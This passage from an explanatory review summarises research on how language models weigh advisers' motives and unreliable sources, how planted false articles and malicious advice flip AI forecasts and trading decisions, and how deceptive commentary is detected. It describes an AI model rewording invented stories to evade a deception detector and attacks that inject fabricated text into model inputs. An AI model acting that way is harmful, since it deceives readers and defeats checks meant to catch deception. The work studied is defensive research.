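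People's judgements come close to the model's predictions in simple cases. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a later paper on the same model, describes an experiment in which 626 American adults judged a recommended credit card, house or medicine. For the credit card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Across the sixteen combinations, the correlations between average judgements and predictions were between 0.94 and 0.99, after the researchers fitted three of the model's parameters to the data.

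In a second experiment, the adviser and listener shared the pay-off, and larger incentives raised trust. An investor who recommends a share and keeps her holding is in a similar position, because she gains only if the price rises for her readers too.

### Short stories and real advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used this theory to test language models in three experiments. The first examined whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to share. Two copies of a model looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the numbers of each colour. The first copy had easier pictures with the same answers. The second copy made a guess, saw a number from the first copy, and could then revise its guess. The researchers labelled the number either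 as advice or as an answer that the second copy had secretly seen.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards another player's answer when they had spied on it than when the player gave it as advice. Like people, they also moved further when the players shared a reward than when the players competed. But when Wu and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, the models moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved little more than a third of the way.

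In the next experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten language models the sixteen advisers from the human study. They asked each one how benevolent the advisers were and how much the payments mattered to them. They put those ratings into the rational model, then compared its predictions with how strongly the language model believed each recommendation.

| Models | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
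|---|---|---|
| Four large models without built-in reasoning | 0.79–0.91 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Three reasoning models | 0.33–0.72 | 0.64–0.86 |
| Three small models | 0.29–0.61 | 0.27–0.70 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, correlated with the rational model at 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but at −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. This is worrying because chatbots are mostly used to help people.

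A high correlation shows that a model distinguishes between advisers in the right way, but the model may still give their advice too much or too little weight. A model that rated every recommendation two points too high would still have a perfect correlation. The experiment also made the motives easy to notice, because all sixteen advisers appeared in one conversation and differed only in their payment and their relationship to the listener.

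For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. Three language models rated each product, how much the channel gained from the deal, and how much viewers could trust the channel. The correlation with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to between 0.03 and 0.31. The language models generally did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details interfered.

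The failure may be smaller than these low figures suggest. Every segment was a paid advertisement, so the incentives probably varied less than bonuses of $0 to $1,000 do, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. Wu and colleagues add that the models may have taken into account how much the channels knew about the products, which the rational model leaves out. The experiment also had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show that the models overrated the advertised products.

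### Failing to notice a motive

A model can accept an interested source's claims because it doesn't detect her motive, or because it detects the motive but doesn't use that information. Telling the model that the fund manager is selling her shares would help only if it hadn't inferred this or hadn't considered it.

Models seem to attribute bad motives less readily than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. In different versions, the doctor keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or the press. The model rated how far duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague explained the doctor's behavior. When the doctor reported the fraud, the model rated self-interest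 about a point lower than people did on a six-point scale. It rated the wish to harm 0.5 to 1 point lower than people did in every version. Four Claude models also rated both motives lower than people did when the doctor reported the fraud.

The model might have represented a suspicion of malice internally without reporting it in its ratings. To check, Wu and Shi used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. The probes' readings for self-interest and the wish to harm didn't differ measurably from the ratings, so the ratings didn't appear to leave out a suspicion. The ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the readings. However, probes detect only the patterns that researchers train them to find, so they could have missed a suspicion that the model represented in another way.

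In a similar story about an insurance company, the model completed a sentence about why an employee had acted as he did. It mentioned a wish to harm his colleagues in at most 1% of completions, compared with 8.5–16.3% of people's answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the figure rose to 55–93%.

Human answers are an imperfect standard, because people may be too cynical about whistleblowers. A whistleblower also differs from an author who recommends shares, so the pattern may not apply to such authors. If it does, a model would be less likely than a person to suspect the fund manager, unless her article or another document gave it a reason to.

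### Failing to use what the model knows

Other tests gave models enough information to distrust a source. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Some imitated encyclopedias or newspapers, and others imitated the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction or unsigned conspiracy texts. They labeled each document with its source and instructed models to ignore untrustworthy ones. The table shows how often three models failed when the unreliable document imitated 4chan, fan fiction or a conspiracy text.

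| Task and failure | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model repeats it | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Two documents disagree, and the model doesn't give the reliable one's answer | 10–28% | 1–28% | 3–16% |
| The model includes the unreliable document's fact in a summary | 20–46% | 41–56% | 5–25% |

When asked separately, all the models in the study could correctly say which sources were better. They mostly used that knowledge when a reliable document offered another answer, but seldom when the only alternative was to say "I don't know". A model reading the fund manager's article about a small drug company is likely to be in the second situation. In one summary, Gemini noted that a piece of fan fiction was creative writing and needed corroboration, but then included a grant programme that appeared only in that piece.

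Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with real news sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them what a named site had supposedly answered. The 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity. Models were barely more likely to make a larger change to their answers for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. Popularity had about twice as much effect as reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but not at favouring reliable sites. Several instructions helped, including asking models to rate a site's reliability before answering.

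### Sources declared unreliable

A prompt can also state outright how often a source is right. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt added that a predictor was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. It then named the predictor's choice for that question. By Bayes' rule, a reader who accepts this description should multiply the odds on the named option by

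3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25% the predictor is guessing, so the factor is 1 and its choice should have no effect. At r = 0 the named option must be wrong, so the factor is 0. The table shows how often two models chose the named option.

| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction given | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0 | 73% | 79% |
| 25% | 1 | 72% | 85% |
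| 95% | 57 | 75% | 94% |

Both models moved towards the answer given by a source that was never right. They could use a direct denial, since they moved away from an option when the prompt said that a professor thought it was not the answer. But they failed to work out what the first source's poor record implied.

The models discounted an openly hostile source more heavily, but not enough. When the prompt attributed an answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the odds on that answer still typically rose by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 8 to 11 when the prompt attributed it to the user's dog. Warning the models not to rely on a retrieved passage also weakened the passage's influence without removing it.

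Guo and colleagues suggest that training may create this habit by rewarding models for following hints. They rewarded a tiny model equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. Their experiment shows that such training can produce the habit, but not that it did so in Gemma or Qwen.

Larger models vary much more. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) took questions that four models had answered correctly and added a statement that a source, whose accuracy they gave, had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often each model switched to that option.

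| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 9% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 28% | 26% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the stated accuracy, GPT-5.4 rarely switched answers, and Qwen deferred to poor sources about as often as to good ones. Switching may be reasonable when a model is unsure of its answer and the source is right 90% of the time. The models switched in 41% of cases when the prompt attributed the wrong option to a subject expert, but in only 12.5% when it attributed that option to most people. Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning where they could, so these models might do better in normal use.

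Models can also use a source's track record to decide how much to trust it, if they are shown that record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models read a log of two villagers' forecasts of the river level over twenty weeks. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave more credence to new forecasts from the more accurate villager, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. A search that finds the fund manager's article will rarely also return a log of her past calls.

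### Acting on bad advice

A model that acts for its user can do more damage by trusting the wrong source. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had to find a safe download among websites that spread viruses, pick the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that repaired a vulnerability. GPT-5, which had the right answer, advised them under instructions either to help or to mislead.

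Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised that by 19.9 points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. With malicious advice, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points on the coding tasks and 75 on the website tasks, though the website figures come from only four tasks. Models that did well without advice weren't reliably better at resisting bad advice.

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate each recommended action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (serves it best). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54, so the models could usually tell that the advice was bad, but they often followed it anyway. This is weaker evidence about how models judge an adviser's motives, because the prompt described the adviser only as external and gave no reason to suspect it.

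### A harness that checks the advice

To protect the models, Robinson and colleagues built a harness, a program that controls what a model sees and combines its answers. It asks the model separately which action the adviser recommends, how good that action is on the scale from −1 to 1, and what the model would do without advice. The model answers the last two questions without seeing the adviser's words, so persuasive writing can't influence those answers.

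The harness uses the rating, v, to update λ, its estimate of how helpful the adviser is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the adviser is helpful becomes

p = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The harness then moves λ part of the way towards p:

new λ = λ + 0.5 · |v| · (p − λ)

When the adviser and the model choose different actions, the harness uses the adviser's action only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without advice.

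Suppose τ is 0.7 and λ starts at 0.5. A recommendation rated −0.5 lowers λ to 0.44, and one rated 0.5 raises it to only 0.56, so the model follows its own choice in both cases. The model follows the first piece of advice only if that advice is rated above about 0.9, and good advice was rated 0.54 on average.

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. Their averages imply roughly the following success rates.

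| Protection | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness prevents most of the harm from malicious advice, but also most of the benefit of good advice. With equal numbers of helpful and malicious advisers, a model using it would succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 71% for a model that ignored all advisers. The harness does better than no protection only if at least a third of advisers are malicious. It could still be worthwhile where one virus does more harm than many missed bargains. But in a field where most experts are honest, a reader who discounted them this heavily would lose a lot of useful analysis. With a lower τ, the harness would accept more advice, both good and bad.

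Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this difference between distrusting everyone and telling good advice from bad. A simulated user challenged seven models' answers, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Suppose one model gives way to 80% of correct challenges and 60% of wrong ones, while another gives way to 40% and 20%. The other model looks more vigilant because wrong challenges fool it less often. Basta and colleagues' measure is

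d′ = z(share of correct challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Both models score 0.59, so they are equally good at telling correct challenges from wrong ones, and one is simply more stubborn.

Only the GPT-6 models discriminated well. Telling the models to change an answer only on evidence they could check mostly affected how readily they changed their answers, and it improved discrimination in only one model. A separate test gave the models a trustworthy fact to check. They acted as customer-support agents and could change an account only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers.

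Citations that the models couldn't check made five of them more likely to give way and four worse at discriminating. Expert commentary is often full of such citations. The fund manager could cite paywalled trial data and analysts' notes, and a model might count them as evidence without reading them.

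## What happens when AI systems forecast or trade on misleading text?

If the fund manager's article misleads a model, the error does harm only when a person or a program acts on it. Some AI systems now search the news, forecast an event or a share price, and pass the forecast to a trader or place an order themselves. Researchers have tested such systems by adding false or slanted text to their input and comparing the results with and without it.

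### Forecasts based on false articles

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built three forecasters on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 17.4 million news articles from Common Crawl and 500 yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by a certain date. For each question, a forecaster searched the articles collected in the previous 60 days, summarised the ones it judged relevant, made five forecasts and took the median as its answer.

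The researchers then added articles that a language model had written to support one answer. In one forecaster, adding a single article supporting "yes" moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%, and adding five moved 74%. Five balanced articles, used as a control, moved 30%, partly because these small models tended to raise their forecasts whenever they read more news. When the researchers ran the forecaster again with nothing added, about 12% of forecasts crossed 50% by chance.

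Lu and Zhang measured the damage to accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average over all questions of

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

The best of the three forecasters scored 0.184 (lower is better) with ordinary news and 0.227 with five balanced articles added. With five false articles arguing against its original forecast, it scored 0.372. Its forecasts were poor even with ordinary news, since only 15% of the events happened and answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, scored 0.074. False articles supporting "no" slightly improved the forecaster's score, to 0.177, because "no" was usually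 right.

The same articles raised the average forecast by 21 to 22 percentage points whether their labels named major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the collection. A forecaster that ignores the publisher is unlikely to discount a source with a vested interest, although the experiment didn't vary what the author stood to gain.

Some of this movement was reasonable. Someone who reads that a company has filed for bankruptcy should think it more likely that the company is insolvent, even if the report might be false. The forecasters went too far because they treated unconfirmed reports as established facts. They also changed their forecasts more after five articles from one hidden author than after a single article, although the repetition added no evidence.

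### Newer models and a misleading average

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar test on five newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. Adding one false article to a model's input reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted the article and 74% of such forecasts on prediction-market questions. Rerunning the models without the article reversed 17% of the stock forecasts. A genuine article in the same position changed about a third as many decisions as the false one.

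The researchers also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions. These systems run many searches, and on stock questions they found the false article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. When the two systems did their own searching, the false article reversed 33% and 41% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it, and 63% and 74% of the political ones. Each archive held only a few thousand passages, so a false article might be harder to find on the open web.

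The false articles barely changed the forecasters' average accuracy on the stock questions, but they changed which forecasts were right.

| Stock questions | Correct direction without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 52% |
| The article turned out to point the right way | 46% | 86% |
| The article turned out to point the wrong way | 50% | 15% |

The researchers chose each article's direction without knowing the outcome, so about half the articles were right by chance. The forecaster in effect adopted the author's guesses. By a rough calculation from these figures, if the author were right 95% of the time, the forecaster would be right 82% of the time. Following the fund manager would therefore look like a good policy until she was selling a large holding.

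Reading false articles on both sides of a question made the models less cautious. On 41 stock questions, 68% of the original forecasts predicted a movement too small to act on, compared with 31% when a model read two false articles that argued opposite directions. Most of the 614 written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about the direction. If these models read an owner's praise of a bank beside a short seller's attack, they might confidently pick a side instead of concluding that they didn't know.

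### When the coverage is real

In the documented market cases, experts seldom invented facts about companies. Zhang and Stadie found that articles closer to the truth had less effect. A genuine article with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, while an invented article reversed 74%.

Genuine articles can also mislead a forecaster. Lu and Zhang noticed that their forecaster made bad errors even before they had added any text, on questions where real coverage pointed to the wrong answer. One example involved a reported letter of apology from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to Donald Trump. They suggest that the model treats any article on the subject as strong evidence. This observation comes closest to the case of expert commentary, because journalists wrote those articles for people rather than for forecasting systems. But it rests on a few examples, and Lu and Zhang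 didn't measure how often such errors happened or examine why the articles were misleading.

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) gave four models genuine news and collected about 93,000 predictions on 111 prediction-market questions about Ukraine. English-language news biased the predictions about territory, which were wrong 64–72% of the time. A model whose training data included the outcomes made errors at the same rate, so the bias seems to have come mainly from the text. Adding Ukrainian military analysis reduced the bias in every model not trained on the outcomes, but their forecasts became only somewhat more accurate.

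English-language coverage can be one-sided because of what reporters can see, what readers want or what officials tell reporters, and the study doesn't separate deliberate deception from the other causes. It shows that a forecaster can go wrong on real news that nobody has tampered with. The Ukrainian analysts also had a stake in the war, so excluding every source with a stake would have removed the text that helped the forecaster.

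### Small changes of emphasis

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how slanted news affects a trading agent, a program that trades based on a language model's decisions. Each day for 60 days, the agent read Bitcoin news and chose to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added versions of real articles in which they had changed the tone, a figure or the stated cause of an event.

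The researchers altered both the news and the agent's instructions, for example by telling it to be overconfident. Together, these alterations changed 16 of the 60 decisions, or 27%. An outside author couldn't alter the instructions, and without that step, 14 decisions changed. Chance may explain many of these changes, since Zhang and Stadie found that rerunning one of their forecasters changed 18% of its decisions.

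The changed decisions didn't reliably lower the agent's return. It fell from 23.5% to 22.3% with the altered news and instructions, but rose to 39.4% with the altered news alone. Two months of trading in one asset is too little to measure an effect on profit. The simulation also lacked features of a real market, such as trading costs and a variety of investors.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

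Markets can often absorb one trader's mistake. Suppose a share is worth $100, and each of 100 traders typically misjudges it by $10. If their errors are independent, the high and low guesses partly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only $1. If all 100 are copies of one program reading the same article, they make the same mistake, and the average is typically wrong by $10.

Most groups of traders fall between these extremes. If σ is the typical size of one trader's error, N the number of traders and ρ the correlation between any two traders' errors, then

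variance of the average error = σ² · [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding traders shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second. With ρ at 0.5, the average of 100 estimates is typically wrong by about $7, and so is the average of a million.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were worth hardly more. Across four different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten forecasters with that correlation would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. The questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be on other questions.

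Better models may not solve the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each model's response that corrected a wrong price and compared the remainders. These were more similar among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 models that found the strongest correlation among the larger and more accurate ones. The paper also cites evidence from real markets that orders for shares in companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Investors may have begun to rely on the same models, but the timing alone can't prove it.

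The direction of misleading text matters as well as the amount. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed false social media posts to a group of cooperating agents that traded Apple shares over one month of past prices. When false posts of random direction made up 75% of the posts the agents read, their return was 1.7 percentage points higher than without false posts. When the false posts made up the same share but were all negative, the return was 4.4 points lower. The pattern held with another small model, but the test covered only one stock over one month.

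### A false story that every trader reads

Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market in which trades moved the price. It had one asset, whose true value began at $100, rose to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. In each round, every copy read the same eight pieces of commentary along with an estimate of the asset's value.

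When the commentary was mixed and vague, the models kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did, because the models' shared judgement was correct. When all eight pieces of commentary claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the models pushed the price away from the true value. In markets made up entirely of these models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

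This was an extreme case because the commentary was unanimous in every round and told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily the models obey instructions. The researchers ran each version only three times, and the simulated market had no well-informed fund to buy the asset when it became too cheap. In a real market, such a fund would limit the underpricing, though perhaps slowly.

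### One false headline

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, included such buyers in their simulation. They first gave each of three recent models 300 shares in a company and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating it. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two in 100%, nearly always selling all their shares. Selling may be sensible for one investor who can't check the report, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of investors sell at once.

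The researchers then let simulated agents trade one share for an hour, using the decisions they had measured. The share was always worth $100, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below that. Without the agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on one of the models, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 400 it did so in all of them. With 400 agents, the price fell to an average low of nearly 10% below the true value. In one run that the researchers traced, it recovered within minutes.

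These numbers are for a thinly traded share. A market ten times as deep needed roughly ten times as many agents to crash. The agents also made their decisions within the same four minutes. When each followed its own schedule of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did in 97%. Real agents might also look for a second source before selling.

The three models responded differently to hoaxes that had once moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex erased $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes, and all three models sold after reading it. But one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly always held its shares after two other hoaxes, a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. It usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

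Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sold in 28% of cases after reading the original Associated Press message, which named President Barack Obama. When it held, it usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. When the message used "the President" instead of his name, the model sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently relied on training data about the incident rather than assessing whether the claim was plausible, and it would have no such data about a new falsehood.

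## How can misleading commentary be detected?

The strongest evidence that commentary is misleading comes from its author's trading records and private messages, but these are hard to get. The author's past predictions are easier to find, and anyone can read the commentary itself. Comparing it with other articles may reveal copying, and a developer can trace a model's false answer back to the text it learned from.

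Whatever evidence a detector uses, most of the articles it flags may be honest, because honest articles are much more common. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 articles mislead, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It flags 40 misleading articles and 95 honest ones, so only about 30% of the flagged articles are misleading:

P(misleading | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

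Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles are misleading, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the honest articles. Only 30% of the articles it flags would be misleading. If it caught every misleading article, that share would rise only to 34%. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged only 1% of honest articles, the share would rise to 81%. Even the original detector could help an investigator, who would have 135 articles to check instead of 1,000. But a program that deleted everything it flagged would remove more than two honest articles for each misleading one.

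### Comparing words with actions

An investigator can compare an author's recommendations with her holdings before and after each one to check whether she traded against her own advice. Luo did this with hedge funds' reported holdings, and prosecutors did it with Left's trades, minute by minute.

The board game Diplomacy allows a cleaner test because everyone sees the moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* looked for deception by comparing players' messages with their later moves, which works only after the victim has lost territory. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to warn the victim in time, using 12 games in which Denis Peskov and colleagues had asked players to mark their own lies. The players marked about 5% of their 17,289 messages as lies.

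Suppose Italy promises France support if France moves an army away from their border. The program translates this offer into moves. It then uses Cicero's estimates of what each position is worth to calculate three quantities:

bait = F(accept, Italy keeps its word) − F(refuse, Italy keeps its word)

switch = F(accept, Italy keeps its word) − F(accept, Italy attacks)

edge = I(accept, Italy attacks) − I(refuse, Italy attacks)

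An offer from Italy is suspicious if it looks attractive to France, would hurt France badly if Italy broke its word, and would increase Italy's gain from attacking. A classifier combines these quantities, which are based on the value of the result to each country, with the wording of the message.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. It flagged 20, of which 19 were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the program could translate into moves. In a larger unlabeled collection, reviewers compared the flagged messages with the players' moves and confirmed about 73% of the flags.

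A Diplomacy player can avoid detection by staying vague about moves. A fund manager has more ways to avoid it. Large American fund managers report most of their shareholdings only once a quarter, up to 45 days after it ends, and don't have to include short positions. She could also buy and sell between two reporting dates, or trade through someone else's account. Even a trade that contradicts the author's advice doesn't prove deception, because honest authors sometimes make such trades, for example when they need cash.

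### Scoring past predictions

If an author's trades are secret, a reader can still check whether her predictions came true. A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The rule is proper if an author gets her best expected score by publishing the probability she really believes. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is proper. If she believes that an event has probability q and publishes p, her expected score is

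q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Lower scores are better. She can't change the last term, which depends on how uncertain the event is, so she does best by setting p equal to q. Suppose the fund manager thinks her drug company has a 20% chance of winning approval. If she publishes 20%, her expected score is 0.16. If she publishes 80% to attract buyers, it rises to 0.52.

An average score over all her forecasts can hide her lies, just as a single reliability rating can. Suppose she publishes 100 forecasts of 80%. She believes 95 of them, and those events happen 80% of the time. The other five concern shares she is selling, and those events happen only 20% of the time. Her expected average score is 0.178, compared with 0.160 if she had always been honest. Luck typically moves an average of 100 such forecasts by 0.024, so a reader couldn't tell from the average that she had lied.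 If the reader scored the five forecasts separately, their expected average would be 0.52. That differs from 0.16 by more than three times the amount luck would typically cause. But the reader would need to know what she was selling to pick out those five.

A commentator can avoid being scored for accuracy by making claims that no outcome can prove wrong, such as that a drug "has real promise" or that shares "could double". A reader might decide that "could" means 30%, but would then be scoring his own interpretation. A price target without a date can't be proved wrong either, because the price could still reach it later. Merrill Lynch's twelve-month ratings were easier to check, but they gave no probabilities.

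Scoring rules also leave out the questions an author chooses not to answer. She could build a good record by making only easy forecasts, or escape a bad one by publishing under a new name. No known study has tested whether proper scoring rules can identify experts who deliberately mislead their rivals.

### Reading the language

Researchers have also looked for signs of lying in the text itself, which requires no record of the author. Psychologists suggest that liars distance themselves from their stories by saying "I" less often, and that they give fewer details because they have no real memory to draw on.

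In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) tested detection on articles whose writers had been secretly paid. A public relations firm had offered to pay Rick Pearson, who wrote for the investment website Seeking Alpha, for false articles promoting certain shares. He went undercover instead and gave his evidence to the SEC, which later charged 27 companies, firms and writers. One paid article praised a company's drug-delivery technology that, according to the SEC, the company had stopped developing more than a year earlier.

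Kogan and colleagues used software to compare 171 paid articles with 334 others by the same 20 authors. The software counts words in more than 80 categories and gives each text an authenticity score from 0 to 100. The paid articles averaged 19 and the others 33. The researchers converted the scores into probabilities with Bayes' rule and flagged only articles with more than a 20% chance of being fake.

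Spoken commentary gives similar clues. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) studied the calls in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to the results, and tried four definitions of "serious". The strictest required the SEC to have accused the company or its executives of fraud or a material misstatement. Deceptive executives used phrases such as "everybody knows" more often. Deceptive chief executives also used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often.

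The table compares these results, using the strictest definition for the calls, with those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Wongkamjan and colleagues gave the model each Diplomacy message, the positions on the board and Cicero's predictions, and asked it whether the message was deceptive.

| Test | Deceptive texts in the sample | Deceptive texts caught | Honest texts wrongly flagged | Flagged texts that were deceptive |
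|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock articles (Kogan and colleagues) | 34% | 10% | 0.3% | 94% |
| Chief executives' calls, top tenth of scores (Larcker and Zakolyukina) | 1.6% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Finance chiefs' calls, top tenth of scores (Larcker and Zakolyukina) | 1.7% | 27% | 10% | 5% |
| Diplomacy messages, Llama (Wongkamjan and colleagues) | 8% | 55% | 45% | 10% |

Only the detector of paid articles was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed 154 of the 171 paid articles. Kogan and colleagues also calibrated it on the same articles they tested it on, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. When they applied it to hundreds of thousands of other articles, it flagged 2.8% and gave those an average 45% chance of being fake. A larger share of the flags on the website are false alarms because fakes are much rarer there than in the test sample, where they made up a third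 of the articles.

The Llama model did barely better than chance. If it had flagged Diplomacy messages at random, 8% of its flags would have been right. Peskov and colleagues' detector, trained on labelled lies, caught 17% of the lies in the messages, and about a quarter of its flags were right.

Newer methods of detecting deception haven't improved accuracy much. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 detectors and estimated that they were 74.4% accurate on samples with equal numbers of lies and truths. Unaided people are about 54% accurate, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). If a detector with 74.4% accuracy were equally good at recognising lies and truths, and 5% of articles were misleading, only about 13% of the articles it flagged would be misleading. Large language models did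 about one percentage point worse than simple statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports in that review studied invented statements, and fake product reviews were the most common material. Detectors also lost nearly five points when researchers tested them on a different dataset. A detector trained on hotel reviews may therefore do worse on expert commentary, where authors often mislead with true statements.

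A detector may also succeed by learning something other than the signs of deception. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, matched 109 calls held before companies corrected their accounts with 218 calls by similar companies. They measured how often a model rated the call before a correction as riskier than its matched calls. A simple text model did so 63% of the time, but a model that used only public facts, such as the company's size, losses and late filings, did so 65% of the time. Adding the text to those facts brought no detectable improvement, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful one.

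A language model with 27 billion parameters scored 67% after the researchers hid the names of companies and people. But it could identify the company from 66% of the transcripts, and it still scored 65% when given only the company's name and the date. Its developers released it after the corrections, so its training data may have included which companies made them. Testing a deception detector on famous old cases could give a misleadingly high score for the same reason.

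An author who knows how a detector responds can also remove the clues it relies on. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on true and invented personal stories, and it classified 78% of them correctly. Llama 3.3 was then asked to reword invented stories that the detector had classified correctly and confidently, so that they looked true. It had up to ten attempts and received the detector's verdict after each. Afterwards, the detector identified only 9% of the reworded stories as invented. People who tried the same task fooled it about half the time.

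Llama was given the detector's result for each attempt, which an author may not have. But an author could get the same feedback from any detector she could use herself. Honest authors who polish their prose with a language model might also remove the clues, or add others by accident.

Readers' suspicions don't reliably identify fake articles. After the SEC revealed the paid articles, Seeking Alpha's readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but Kogan and colleagues found that these words didn't predict which articles were fake. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), the published version of their study, reports that trading volume for small companies fell by 23.5%. Investors trusted all news on websites like Seeking Alpha less, including honest articles.

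### Checking whether sources are independent

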